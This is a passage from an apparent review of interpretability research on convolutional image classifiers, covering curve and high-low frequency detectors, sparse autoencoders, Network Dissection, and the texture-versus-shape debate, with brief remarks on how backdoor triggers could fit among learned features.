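The weights show how some of the families arise. Gabor filters in conv2d0 usually come in pairs, with one the negative of the other. After the rectifier, the vertical-edge filter described earlier gives 24 for a dark-to-bright edge and 0 for a bright-to-dark one, and its negative gives the reverse. A conv2d1 unit that adds the two gives 24 in both cases, so it responds to a vertical edge whichever side is dark. Such units, called complex Gabors, resemble the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. A unit in mixed3a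 that responds to the absence of colour is even simpler. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour in its field suppresses it.

The standard account starts to fit less well in the last row of the table. Units for eyes and small heads appear less than halfway through the network, and they respond to things that are hard to describe without naming an object. The boundary units in mixed3b combine edges, colour changes and texture changes, so they are not simple either. But the same layer has units that respond to a spot of one colour surrounded by another, which would fit in a much earlier layer. Many other units fall in between. Some respond to certain animal body parts but also to many other patterns, and *An Overview of Early Vision* does not give them a neat label.

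The families are also partly a matter of judgement. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" calls them ad hoc and reports that many units received only a few minutes' attention. Automated labels can be worse. Network Dissection, a method that matches units to labelled objects, links one mixed3b unit most closely to cats, although the unit appears to respond to whiskers pointing left.

### Building a curve detector

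Curves make a good test case because they are easy to draw and the units that respond to them are only a few layers from the pixels. The ten curve units in mixed3b respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Their receptive fields are at most 91 pixels wide, so each can cover about a quarter of a circle of that radius.

Curve detection begins with the edge detectors of the first two layers. Units in conv2d2 combine these into lines and tiny curves made of short edge segments, units in mixed3a respond to longer curves, and units in mixed3b combine those. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the last step, in which a 5 by 5 grid of weights links each earlier curve unit to each later one. If both units respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along the curve. If their orientations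 differ slightly, the weights are often larger on the side of the curve that better matches the earlier unit. If the earlier unit is tuned to the opposite orientation, the weights are negative all along the curve.

A simplified version shows why this works. Five points lie along an arc whose tangent turns from −40° to 40° in steps of 20°. At each point, an earlier unit responds to the expected tangent, and its output falls steadily from 1 for an exact match to 0 for an error of 40° or more. The later unit adds the five outputs and a bias of −2.

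| Input | Error at the five points | Sum | Output after bias and rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching arc | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° | 5 | 3 |
| Arc rotated by 20° | 20°, 20°, 20°, 20°, 20° | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight line | 40°, 20°, 0°, 20°, 40° | 2 | 0 |
| Arc bending the other way | 80°, 40°, 0°, 40°, 80° | 1 | 0 |

All except the rotated arc have the same middle segment, but only the matching arc has the right tangent at every point. The negative weights in the real network probably sharpen the result further. Curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in mixed3b do not.

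When Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activated one of the mixed3b units, its activation fell off in a bell shape around its preferred angle while the next unit's activation rose. Drawn curves raised the units' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. Changing the colour of a drawn curve or filling it in made little difference, and the units responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow range of angles, as expected from their construction, because a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius. However, the tuning was not completely smooth, and barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

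The drawings are strong evidence that curves cause the activation and that the units respond to many kinds of curve. A second function is harder to rule out. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated one of the units. Photographs that activated it strongly nearly always contained a suitable curve, but they are rare, and the unit is active at all in only 11% of cases. Clear and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the unit's average output.

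Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labelling missed. To support this, they made pictures of what had activated the unit in those photographs, and many showed curves. But the method builds these pictures from the mixed3a units that fed into the curve unit, and many of those are curve detectors themselves, so the pictures would tend to contain curves whatever was in the photograph.

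None of this shows how much the network relies on its curve units. *Curve Detectors* mentions ablation as a technique but reports no ablation results. The closest evidence is in *Zoom In*, which describes a version of the curve detectors with every weight set by hand to follow the construction above. This version behaved much like the original, which supports the account of how the units work but does not measure their effect on the network's predictions.

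### High-low frequency detectors

Researchers expected to find curve detectors, partly because animals have them, but were surprised by fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth or coarse patterns on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes these units. They often respond where the edge of a sharp object, such as a hummingbird's head feathers, meets a blurred background. This could suggest that they detect objects.

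Tests with synthetic images indicate otherwise. The researchers drew patterns with high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other, then varied the angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded over a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen units covered the full circle. The units also respond to the text of a watermark and to the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, where there may be no boundary between objects. By the definition above, they count as primitives, though not obvious ones.

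The weights again show a simple construction. The inputs from conv2d2 fall into two groups, one responding to high frequencies at almost any angle and the other to low frequencies. Each detector gives the first group positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and reverses this for the second group. The same two groups appeared in AlexNet and in a 50-layer ResNet, which lack the bottleneck that InceptionV1 has between these two layers. This suggests that the groups are not an artefact of that bottleneck, which forces the connection through a small number of channels.

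The detectors contribute most to units for object boundaries. Of the 20 units in mixed3b that draw on them most heavily, eight respond to boundaries of some kind, and these mostly respond the same way whichever side has the fine detail. The detectors also sit at similar depths in InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and the ResNet, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. A version of AlexNet trained on scenes instead of objects has some likely examples too. Unless all these photo collections share some quirk, the detectors seem to reflect something general about photographs.

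### Features that no single unit shows

The inventory counts units, but a layer can also represent a feature as a pattern of activity across several units. Suppose two units each respond to curves at 80° and to one other feature, which differs between them. Neither would be classified as a curve detector, but their sum would respond most strongly to curves at 80°. Storing more features than there are units in this way is called superposition.

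A sparse autoencoder searches for such combinations. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations a as a sum

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, often from a list much longer than the number of units, and each f says how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the use of many directions at once, so each image needs only a few.

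The ten curve units in mixed3b leave two large gaps in the range of angles. Some other units, which respond to curves at two angles, help fill these gaps, but not cleanly. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled such gaps. The method also split some units with several functions into simpler features. Curves therefore take up more of the early layers than the count of ten units suggests, and the other shares in the inventory may be inaccurate for the same reason.

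In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied a later variant of sparse autoencoders to layers mixed4a to mixed4e and found examples of related features grouped in one of the network's parallel branches. This resembles the split between grey and coloured filters in AlexNet.

Combinations of units may also explain why Gu and colleagues found no first-layer filter dedicated to the sticker in their traffic-sign network. Ordinary filters would respond to the sticker's edges, corners and colour, and the network could detect the sticker from their combined responses.

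### What the architecture forces and what training adds

The architecture limits how complicated an early unit's response can be, as well as how much of the image it can respond to. A first-layer unit computes max(0, w·x + b), where x is the patch, measured relative to plain grey. Reversing the patch's contrast changes w·x to −w·x, so if one version raises the output above its level for grey, the other cannot. A complex Gabor unit responds to both versions, so it needs at least two layers. Detecting a dog's head at any angle presumably takes many more.

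The architecture limits how complex a feature can be at each depth, but training determines which features appear within that limit. An untrained network has the same receptive fields and the same formula as a trained one, but its filters are noise, so these limits don't explain why the first layer of a trained network detects edges.

### The order in which layers settle

Lower layers also typically settle earlier in training than upper layers. Zeiler and Fergus followed randomly chosen units through 70 passes over the data and found that the lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. They judged this by eye from one image per unit at each of eight points in training, so it is a rough observation.

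In 2017, Maithra Raghu and colleagues used a method called SVCCA to compare a network's layers during training with the same layers at the end. SVCCA keeps the directions that account for most of the variation in a layer's activations, then measures how closely they match the directions at another time or in another network, allowing for any linear change of coordinates. The layers near the input reached their final form first, so the researchers suggested saving computation by freezing those layers partway through training.

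The early layers may settle first partly because the later layers depend on them. A unit that combines edges into curves cannot settle while the edge detectors are still changing, whereas the input to the first layer never changes. But this doesn't explain why the first layer learns edges so quickly, when its only error signal comes through upper layers that are still poorly trained. Two papers from 2026 suggest that the necessary information is readily available in the images.

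### A hierarchy learned without labels

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, built an 11-layer network whose features come entirely from the statistics of photographs. Efficient coding is the idea from neuroscience that a visual system adapts to represent its usual input economically. Each layer of their network works as follows:

1. Apply nine fixed filters to every channel. Eight are oriented wavelets, which resemble Gabor filters, and one blurs the image. Three colour channels become 27.
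2. Discard the sign of the wavelet responses, so that only their strength remains, and normalise the results.
3. Average each channel over the image, and compute how the averages vary together across 10,000 photographs.
4. Keep the combinations of channels that vary most, which are the principal components, and pass these on to the next layer.

Although the procedure uses no labels and no backpropagation, the photographs that most activated each channel showed a progression from edges and colours in the early layers to textures, shapes and objects in the later ones.

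To test whether the last layer's features meant anything to people, Passi and colleagues showed participants 24 photographs from one end of a channel's range and asked which of two other groups matched them. Participants chose correctly in 87% of trials, compared with 68% for an untrained network of the same design and 96% for one trained with labels on a million images. When only the last layer learned and the rest stayed random, accuracy was 60%, so the features depend on learning at every level.

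They then froze the early layers and trained the others to classify objects. Freezing up to five of the eleven layers reduced accuracy only a little, whereas freezing five random layers reduced it a lot. Labels therefore seem to add little to the first half of this network, though the later layers still needed them for good accuracy.

The experiment cannot explain where edge detectors come from, because its designers built them in. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that an algorithm learns edge-like filters without labels when it describes patches of natural scenes with as few active elements as possible. Passi's network shows that much of the later progression can also follow from image statistics, at least once edges are available at every layer.

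### A theory of which features come first

In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of how labels shape each layer. Their procedure, Neural LoFi, replaces training with an explicit calculation. For a task with two classes, let y be 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and let z be the list of features a layer receives. At the first layer, z is the list of pixels.

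1. Average y z zᵀ over the training images to get a matrix C.
2. Find the eigenvectors v of C with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign. Each eigenvalue equals the average of y(v·z)², so it measures how much the squared response along v differs between the classes.
3. Project z onto these directions and onto the one most correlated with y itself. Then mix the results with random weights, and apply a non-linear function to get the features for the next layer.
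4. After the last layer, fit an ordinary linear classifier.

Squaring matters because reversing an edge's contrast flips the sign of the filter's output. Suppose the vertical-edge filter gives 24 and −24 equally often on vehicles, and 12 and −12 equally often on animals. Its average output is zero for both classes, so the raw output does not predict the label. The squares average 576 for vehicles and 144 for animals. With equal numbers of each class, the average weighted by y is (144 − 576)/2 = −216, whereas a filter of the same size that responds equally strongly to both classes scores zero. Passi's network also keeps the leading eigenvectors of a similar matrix, but without y, so it selects directions that vary a lot whether or not they help to tell the classes apart.

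The connection to ordinary training depends on an approximation. Dandi and colleagues assume that training starts from very small weights, much smaller in each successive layer, and proceeds one layer at a time. Early in training, each step then changes a unit's weights w by roughly a constant plus a multiple of Cw. Repeated steps make the components of w along the leading eigenvectors of C grow exponentially, so they soon dominate the others.

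On this theory, a layer learns a feature if the feature is simple in terms of the previous layer's output and its correlation with the label exceeds the noise from having a limited number of images. This noise shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of images, so with more data a layer can learn features that correlate more weakly with the label. The first layer works from raw pixels, so it can learn local contrasts but not dog heads. Once the network has learned edges, combinations of edges become simple enough for the next layer to learn, and later layers build on these in the same way.

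A solvable problem shows how learning intermediate features can reduce the number of training examples needed. The label depends on a quadratic function of hidden variables, which are themselves quadratic functions of d random inputs, so the combined function has degree 4. A method with fixed features needs on the order of d^4 examples to learn anything. Neural LoFi finds the hidden variables first and, in the version tested, needs on the order of d^2.5. For d = 100, that is about 100,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

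Dandi and colleagues also tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by having it separate animals from vehicles. Applied directly to pixels, it produced a colour-sensitive filter followed by filters for local contrast and edges, much like those in a trained first layer. In deeper layers, the features responded to fewer and more structured patterns. With few images or early in training, the procedure classified about as well as gradient descent or better, but gradient descent did better with more data and time. In a fully connected version, individual features became stable near the number of images that the theory predicted.

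The theory is less convincing as an explanation of why lower layers settle first, because it assumes that training proceeds layer by layer. When the researchers trained a network that way, each layer moved towards the predicted features in turn, but this clear sequence disappeared when they trained all the layers together, as is usual. The theory is presented as a simplified model of learning, and it describes only the early phase of training on a simple two-class task.

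Its criterion doesn't distinguish between natural features and planted ones. A bright pixel in the corner of an image is a very simple feature, and in poisoned training data it predicts the target label. If enough images contain it, the first layer should learn it, though a convolutional layer averages over all positions, which dilutes a trigger that occupies only one. Dandi and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain the apparent trigger filters that Gu and colleagues found in the first layer of their digit network.

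## Parts, objects and textures in the deeper layers

The best-known evidence that deep units respond to objects comes from Zeiler and Fergus, who made projections for a random selection of feature maps in layers 2 to 5. Maps in layer 2 responded to corners, those in layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh patterns, and those in layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs. Maps in layer 5 responded to objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in many poses.

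Even these pictures do not show a clean progression from textures to objects. The layer-5 map described earlier responded to grass, a texture, while other maps in the same layer responded to dogs.

Zeiler and Fergus also measured how the layers respond to changes in an image, which does not depend on a viewer's description. They shifted, rotated and rescaled five images by varying amounts and recorded how much the activations changed. Small changes to the images had a large effect in layer 1 but a much smaller one in layer 7, the last hidden layer. The probability of the correct class was also stable when the images were shifted or rescaled, though usually not when they were rotated. Activations in the deep layers therefore depend less on exact position and size. Pooling would produce some of this tolerance even in an untrained network, so learning explains only part of it.

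### Covering parts of a dog

In the grey-square test, Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the network's predictions. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square covered the face but not the ball, the network predicted "tennis ball". They conclude that the network locates the object instead of relying on its surroundings. But covering the dog's face removes both its shape and the texture of its fur.

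In a second test, Zeiler and Fergus checked whether the network responds to the same part in the same way across images. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each. For each photograph, they computed the change in a layer's activations, ε = x − x̃, where x is from the original and x̃ from the masked version. They kept only the sign of each component and measured how often the signs differed between pairs of dogs. A low score means that masking the part changes the same activations in the same direction in every dog.

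| Masked region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the eyes have clearly lower scores than random regions, while the nose's difference from random regions is within the margin of error. Zeiler and Fergus take this as a sign that layer 5 matches parts across images to some degree. In layer 7 the difference almost disappears, which they tentatively attribute to the upper layers separating one breed from another.

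The positions of the masks could explain both results. Each activation in layer 5 corresponds to a particular place in the image, and the left eyes of dogs facing the camera are likely to be in similar places. If the random masks landed in different places from one photograph to the next, they would change different activations whether or not the network had learned to recognize eyes. Layer 7 is fully connected, so its activations have no positions and this effect would disappear. Masking the same arbitrary spot in all five photographs would have been a better control.

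### Matching units to labelled concepts

Projections leave it to the viewer to put a unit's feature into words. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step by comparing each unit's activations with images whose contents already had labels. Their collection, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including 584 kinds of object but only 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, while texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. The procedure for one unit is as follows:

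1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call the marked area M.
4. For each concept, with labelled area L, compute the overlap score |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L| over the whole collection. This is the area that M and L share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.
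5. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

The cut-off in step 5 is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels in total and lamps cover 2,000. An overlap of 116 pixels gives 116/2,884, or just over 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector although only about 12% of the area it marks is lamp. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how networks compare.

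The threshold in step 2 also limits the score. If the marked area is 0.5% of all pixels and a colour covers more than 12.5% of them, the score cannot reach 0.04 even when every marked pixel has that colour. The method may therefore miss units that respond to common colours.

With such a low cut-off, some matches might be accidental. Bau and colleagues checked this in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 units, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. This loses no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation and the network can make the same predictions. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Most of the matches therefore depend on the particular units that training produced, and a random direction in the same layer would seldom match a concept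 as well.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, gives counts for all five convolutional layers of the scene-trained AlexNet. The counts are based on short phrases written by human raters to describe the image patches that most activated each unit. Other raters judged whether each phrase was valid.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
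|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a valid description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

The overall trend matches the standard account. Among units with a valid description, the share for colours falls from 63% in layer 1 to 6% in layer 5, while the share for objects rises from 4% to 59%. But object units are already common in layer 3, and texture units are most numerous in layer 4. Part units are rare in every layer and never outnumber object units, so this network doesn't have a parts stage before an objects stage. Layer 5 still has 35 units for colours or textures, which is enough for a plain yellow sticker to activate ordinary units there.

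A rater's description may not match what a unit detects. Raters described two units in layer 1 as detecting objects, but these units' receptive fields are only 11 pixels wide, too small for almost any object. Presumably the units respond to a colour or texture that the object usually has, and raters named the object because they recognised it in the patches. Only half of the raters' votes supported these two descriptions, compared with 90% for the object units in layer 5. The same mistake could be harder to notice in a deep layer, where the patches are large enough to show the whole object.

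The automatic labels have similar problems. Raters accepted 37% of them in layer 1 and 71% in layer 5. They described one layer-4 unit as responding to windows, while the method labelled it "chequered". A row of windows is also a chequered pattern, so both descriptions fit the same images, and choosing between them would require images that contain one without the other. For another layer-4 unit, the raters chose "horizontal lines", while the automatic label was "crosswalk".

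### Object units in a scene classifier

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. This time, the concepts came from a segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. Parts therefore peak before objects in this network, but the earlier layer matched only three more kinds of part than the last.

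One unit in the last convolutional layer responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels included only scenes such as "airfield" and "runway". A threshold on this unit's activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, on ImageNet photographs that the network had not trained on. Because these photographs came from a different collection, the unit probably does not depend on a quirk of the training data. It might still respond to something typical of aeroplanes, such as smooth metal against the sky.

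In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues also tested whether the network uses such units. For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When they set these four to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%. Other classes gave similar results.

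The units that matched a concept best were important to more classes, which counts against the earlier suggestion that easily understood units matter less than others. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the "snow" and "tree" units detect objects. A unit that responded to any smooth white area could give the same results for snow, and one that responded to the texture of foliage could do so for trees.

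### Windows above wheels

The weights between layers give more direct evidence about whether the arrangement of an object's parts matters. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of InceptionV1. Its strongest inputs include window and wheel units in the previous layer. The window unit raises the car detector's activation at the top of the filter's grid, and the wheel unit raises it at the bottom.

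A simplified version has two positions, top and bottom. A window adds 1 at the top and subtracts 1 at the bottom, a wheel does the opposite, and the bias is −1. A car the right way up gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which the rectifier turns into 0. A house with windows at the top and no wheels gives 1 − 1 = 0. In a jumble with windows and wheels in both positions, their contributions cancel, leaving the bias of −1, which the rectifier also turns into 0. A unit that added up windows and wheels regardless of position would respond to the upside-down car and the jumble at least as strongly as to the real car.

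InceptionV1 uses a longer chain of the same kind to detect dogs. Over several layers, one set of units responds to dog heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right, and each set suppresses the other. Some units respond to a head attached to a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. Later units combine the two sets and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this structure, since the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

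Both accounts come mainly from reading the weights. The dog circuit also has shorter connections that bypass the left and right sets. Photographs of upside-down cars would be a simple test of the car detector. Still, if the detector responded only to a texture, its weights would be hard to explain, because they depend on position and a texture looks much the same everywhere.

Neighbouring activations in mixed4c are 16 input pixels apart, and the layer's widest filters are 5 by 5, so the centres of the window and wheel inputs can be at most 64 pixels apart in a 224-pixel image. The arrangement of windows and wheels is larger than a patch of texture but may be smaller than a car that fills the photograph.

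### Units with several meanings

Many deep units do not fit a single description. One unit in mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues rule out a hidden feature common to all three, because images optimised to activate the unit show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They call such units polysemantic. *Network Dissection* keeps only the best-scoring label for each unit, so it would record at most one of the three.

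The car detector shows how such units can arise. The weights into the next layer spread the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs, rather than passing it to an equally clear car unit. This is an example of the superposition described earlier. Suppose one unit responds to huskies and another to poodles, and a car activates both. A later unit can add the two outputs and subtract 1. A husky alone gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the later unit can recover the car feature without a dedicated car unit in the layer before it. If a husky and a poodle appear together, however, the later unit responds as if there were a car. Olah and colleagues suggest that this arrangement saves units with little downside as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

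Units in deeper layers may also repeat features that earlier layers capture. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained an AlexNet without labels by repeatedly grouping images by their activations and training the network to predict each image's group. Some filters in the last convolutional layers responded to images of particular objects. Others seemed to repeat textures that earlier layers had captured, and a few appeared to respond to photographic effects such as a blurred background.

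Caron and colleagues judged this from images optimised to activate each filter and the photographs that activated it most, and a network trained with labels may have fewer such repeats. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained without human labels generally had many texture detectors and few object detectors. But their AlexNet trained on labelled scenes also had 23 texture units in its last convolutional layer.

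Sparse autoencoders can separate the features that share a unit, as Gorton's work on curve detectors showed for the early layers of InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines every layer of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. In a blind comparison, raters found the autoencoder's features more interpretable than single units at every layer. The features progressed from colours and lines in the early layers to objects in the later ones. Those in the middle layers were harder to interpret and included vanishing points and the narrow space between two objects.

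The progression therefore isn't an artefact of looking at single units, at least in these transformers. It is reasonable to expect the same in convolutional networks, but the architectures differ enough that this would need to be tested.

### The case for local textures

Critics of the standard account argue that deep features are mostly local textures that correlate with objects. Olah and colleagues complain that people in this debate often lack clear words for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates with an object. One way to tell the two apart is to rearrange the pieces of the object, which should weaken an object detector's response but leave a texture detector's about the same.

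Optimised images are ambiguous on this point. Zhu and Cangelosi made them for MobileNet, a small convolutional network. The middle layers produced honeycombs, grids and spirals, and the deep layers produced fur, eyes and flower-like shapes, often repeated across the image. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the repetition may help the network cope with changes in pose and size. The method might also cause the repetition, because an image that maximises a whole feature map will repeat the unit's preferred pattern at every position.

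Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared how networks and people classify images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard 50-layer ResNet's top three classes for it were Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%, indri, a kind of lemur, with 26.4%, and black swan, with 9.6%.

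The networks classified most such images by texture, while people classified most of them by shape. The same ResNet architecture learned to rely on shape when Geirhos and Michaelis trained it on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet altered by style transfer. So the texture bias depended on both the network and its training data.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a variant of the 50-layer ResNet with small receptive fields that cannot use the overall arrangement of an image. It collects evidence for each class from small patches of the image and combines it without regard to where the patches were. If the eyes, nose and mouth of a face were moved apart, the network's output would stay much the same, as long as each patch stayed intact.

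BagNet had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs when it used patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. That is better than AlexNet, which BagNet could match with patches of only 17 by 17 pixels. Brendel and Bethge conclude that later networks improved on older patch-based methods mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy.

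BagNet can classify most ImageNet photographs from local patches alone, so high accuracy on ImageNet is no longer evidence that a network recognises the shapes of whole objects. This doesn't show that an ordinary ResNet, which can use the whole image, relies only on such patches.

BagNet also separates depth from receptive field size, which usually increase together. Its patches are about as wide as the receptive fields around layer 2 of the Zeiler and Fergus network, but it applies many more layers to each patch, so its features are presumably far more complicated than that layer's corners and colour edges.

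### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises several objections to the cue-conflict experiment. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so the "texture" cue contains some shape. It also fills the background with the texture, whereas the shape appears only once. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A cue can also determine the network's answer in a conflict image because it is more conspicuous, even if the network depends on another cue in ordinary photographs.

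Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They chose 50 photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as aeroplane and knife. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the blocks, each about 75 pixels wide. A 6 by 6 grid, with blocks about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted the shapes of parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

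The table gives each model's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match images with text, and the other models are convolutional.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
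| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet with basic training loses about a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture, but almost three quarters when shuffling breaks up the parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. With the same architecture, a modern training procedure more than doubles the score on the 6 by 6 shuffle. EfficientNet does badly despite its newer design and training, so the training procedure is not the only factor.

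The comparison between texture and shape is less even than it looks in the table. By the researchers' measures, a smoothing filter with almost the same settings left 52% of the texture in a sample of photographs, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. This difference may partly explain why the network lost less accuracy from smoothing than from shuffling. Shuffling also creates false edges between blocks. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that some modern training procedures include similar disruptions, which could give networks trained that way an advantage.

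Tests that remove one cue can also mislead when cues are redundant. A network that can recognise a zebra from either its stripes or its outline will still recognise it when only one of them is removed, so it would appear to rely on neither. Burgert and colleagues partly address this by weakening two cues at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape was left intact, lower when only texture was, and close to zero when only colour was. This is better evidence that shape matters than the single-cue results are.

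The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Geirhos and Michaelis had already shown that texture bias depends on training, so the claim that it is not inherent is consistent with their results. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the cue-conflict test may have measured reliance on local shape, since elephant skin includes folds and wrinkles as well as fine grain. On either interpretation, a ResNet with ordinary training relies more than people do on details a few dozen pixels across.

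Other replies distinguish what a layer contains from what the network uses. Burgert and colleagues cite 2021 work by Md Amirul Islam and others as evidence that deep layers contain information about shape but classification does not consistently use it. If so, a network can have a proper car detector and still label a cat as an elephant.

The balance also changes with the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNets on medical images, most of the networks depended heavily on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs depended more on texture, probably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above.

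### What depth adds

More complex features become possible and more common in deeper layers. These layers have more units that combine several parts in a particular arrangement and still respond when the object moves or turns. The circuits in InceptionV1 show the arrangement most directly, and the shuffling results are consistent with them. Blocks 75 pixels wide can hold parts up to 64 pixels apart, while blocks 37 pixels wide would separate many of them. The ResNet with basic training lost far more accuracy with the smaller blocks, although it is a different network from the one with the car detector.

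Colour and texture units remain in the last convolutional layer, some deep filters seem to repeat earlier ones, and parts don't reliably come before objects. A stricter version of the hierarchy, in which each layer handles one kind of feature and passes on only more complex ones, therefore does not hold. The evidence also doesn't support the claim that a standard network's predictions depend mainly on the outlines of whole objects. A backdoor trigger that is simple, local and always the same would therefore fit among the features of a deep layer.

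## Whether deep features are tied to the training task

Accounts of deep layers often call their features "high-level", "abstract" or "class-specific" as though these words meant the same thing. At least four properties are involved:

- A feature is late if it appears near the network's output.
- It is complex if it combines many simpler patterns in a particular arrangement.
- It is invariant if the activation stays much the same when the image changes in some way, for instance when the object moves.
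- It is task-specific if it is useful mainly for the classes in the training data.

These properties tend to increase together, but for any two of them, one can be high while the other is low. The examples in the table come from networks described above, except the pose unit, which Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) found in GoogLeNet in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*.

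| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Late but not complex | The colour units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet |
| Late but not invariant | The output of the Zeiler and Fergus network, which usually changed when the image rotated |
| Late but not task-specific | The aeroplane unit in a scene classifier, which also picked out aeroplanes in a collection of object photographs |
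| Complex but not invariant | InceptionV1's units for dog heads that face left |
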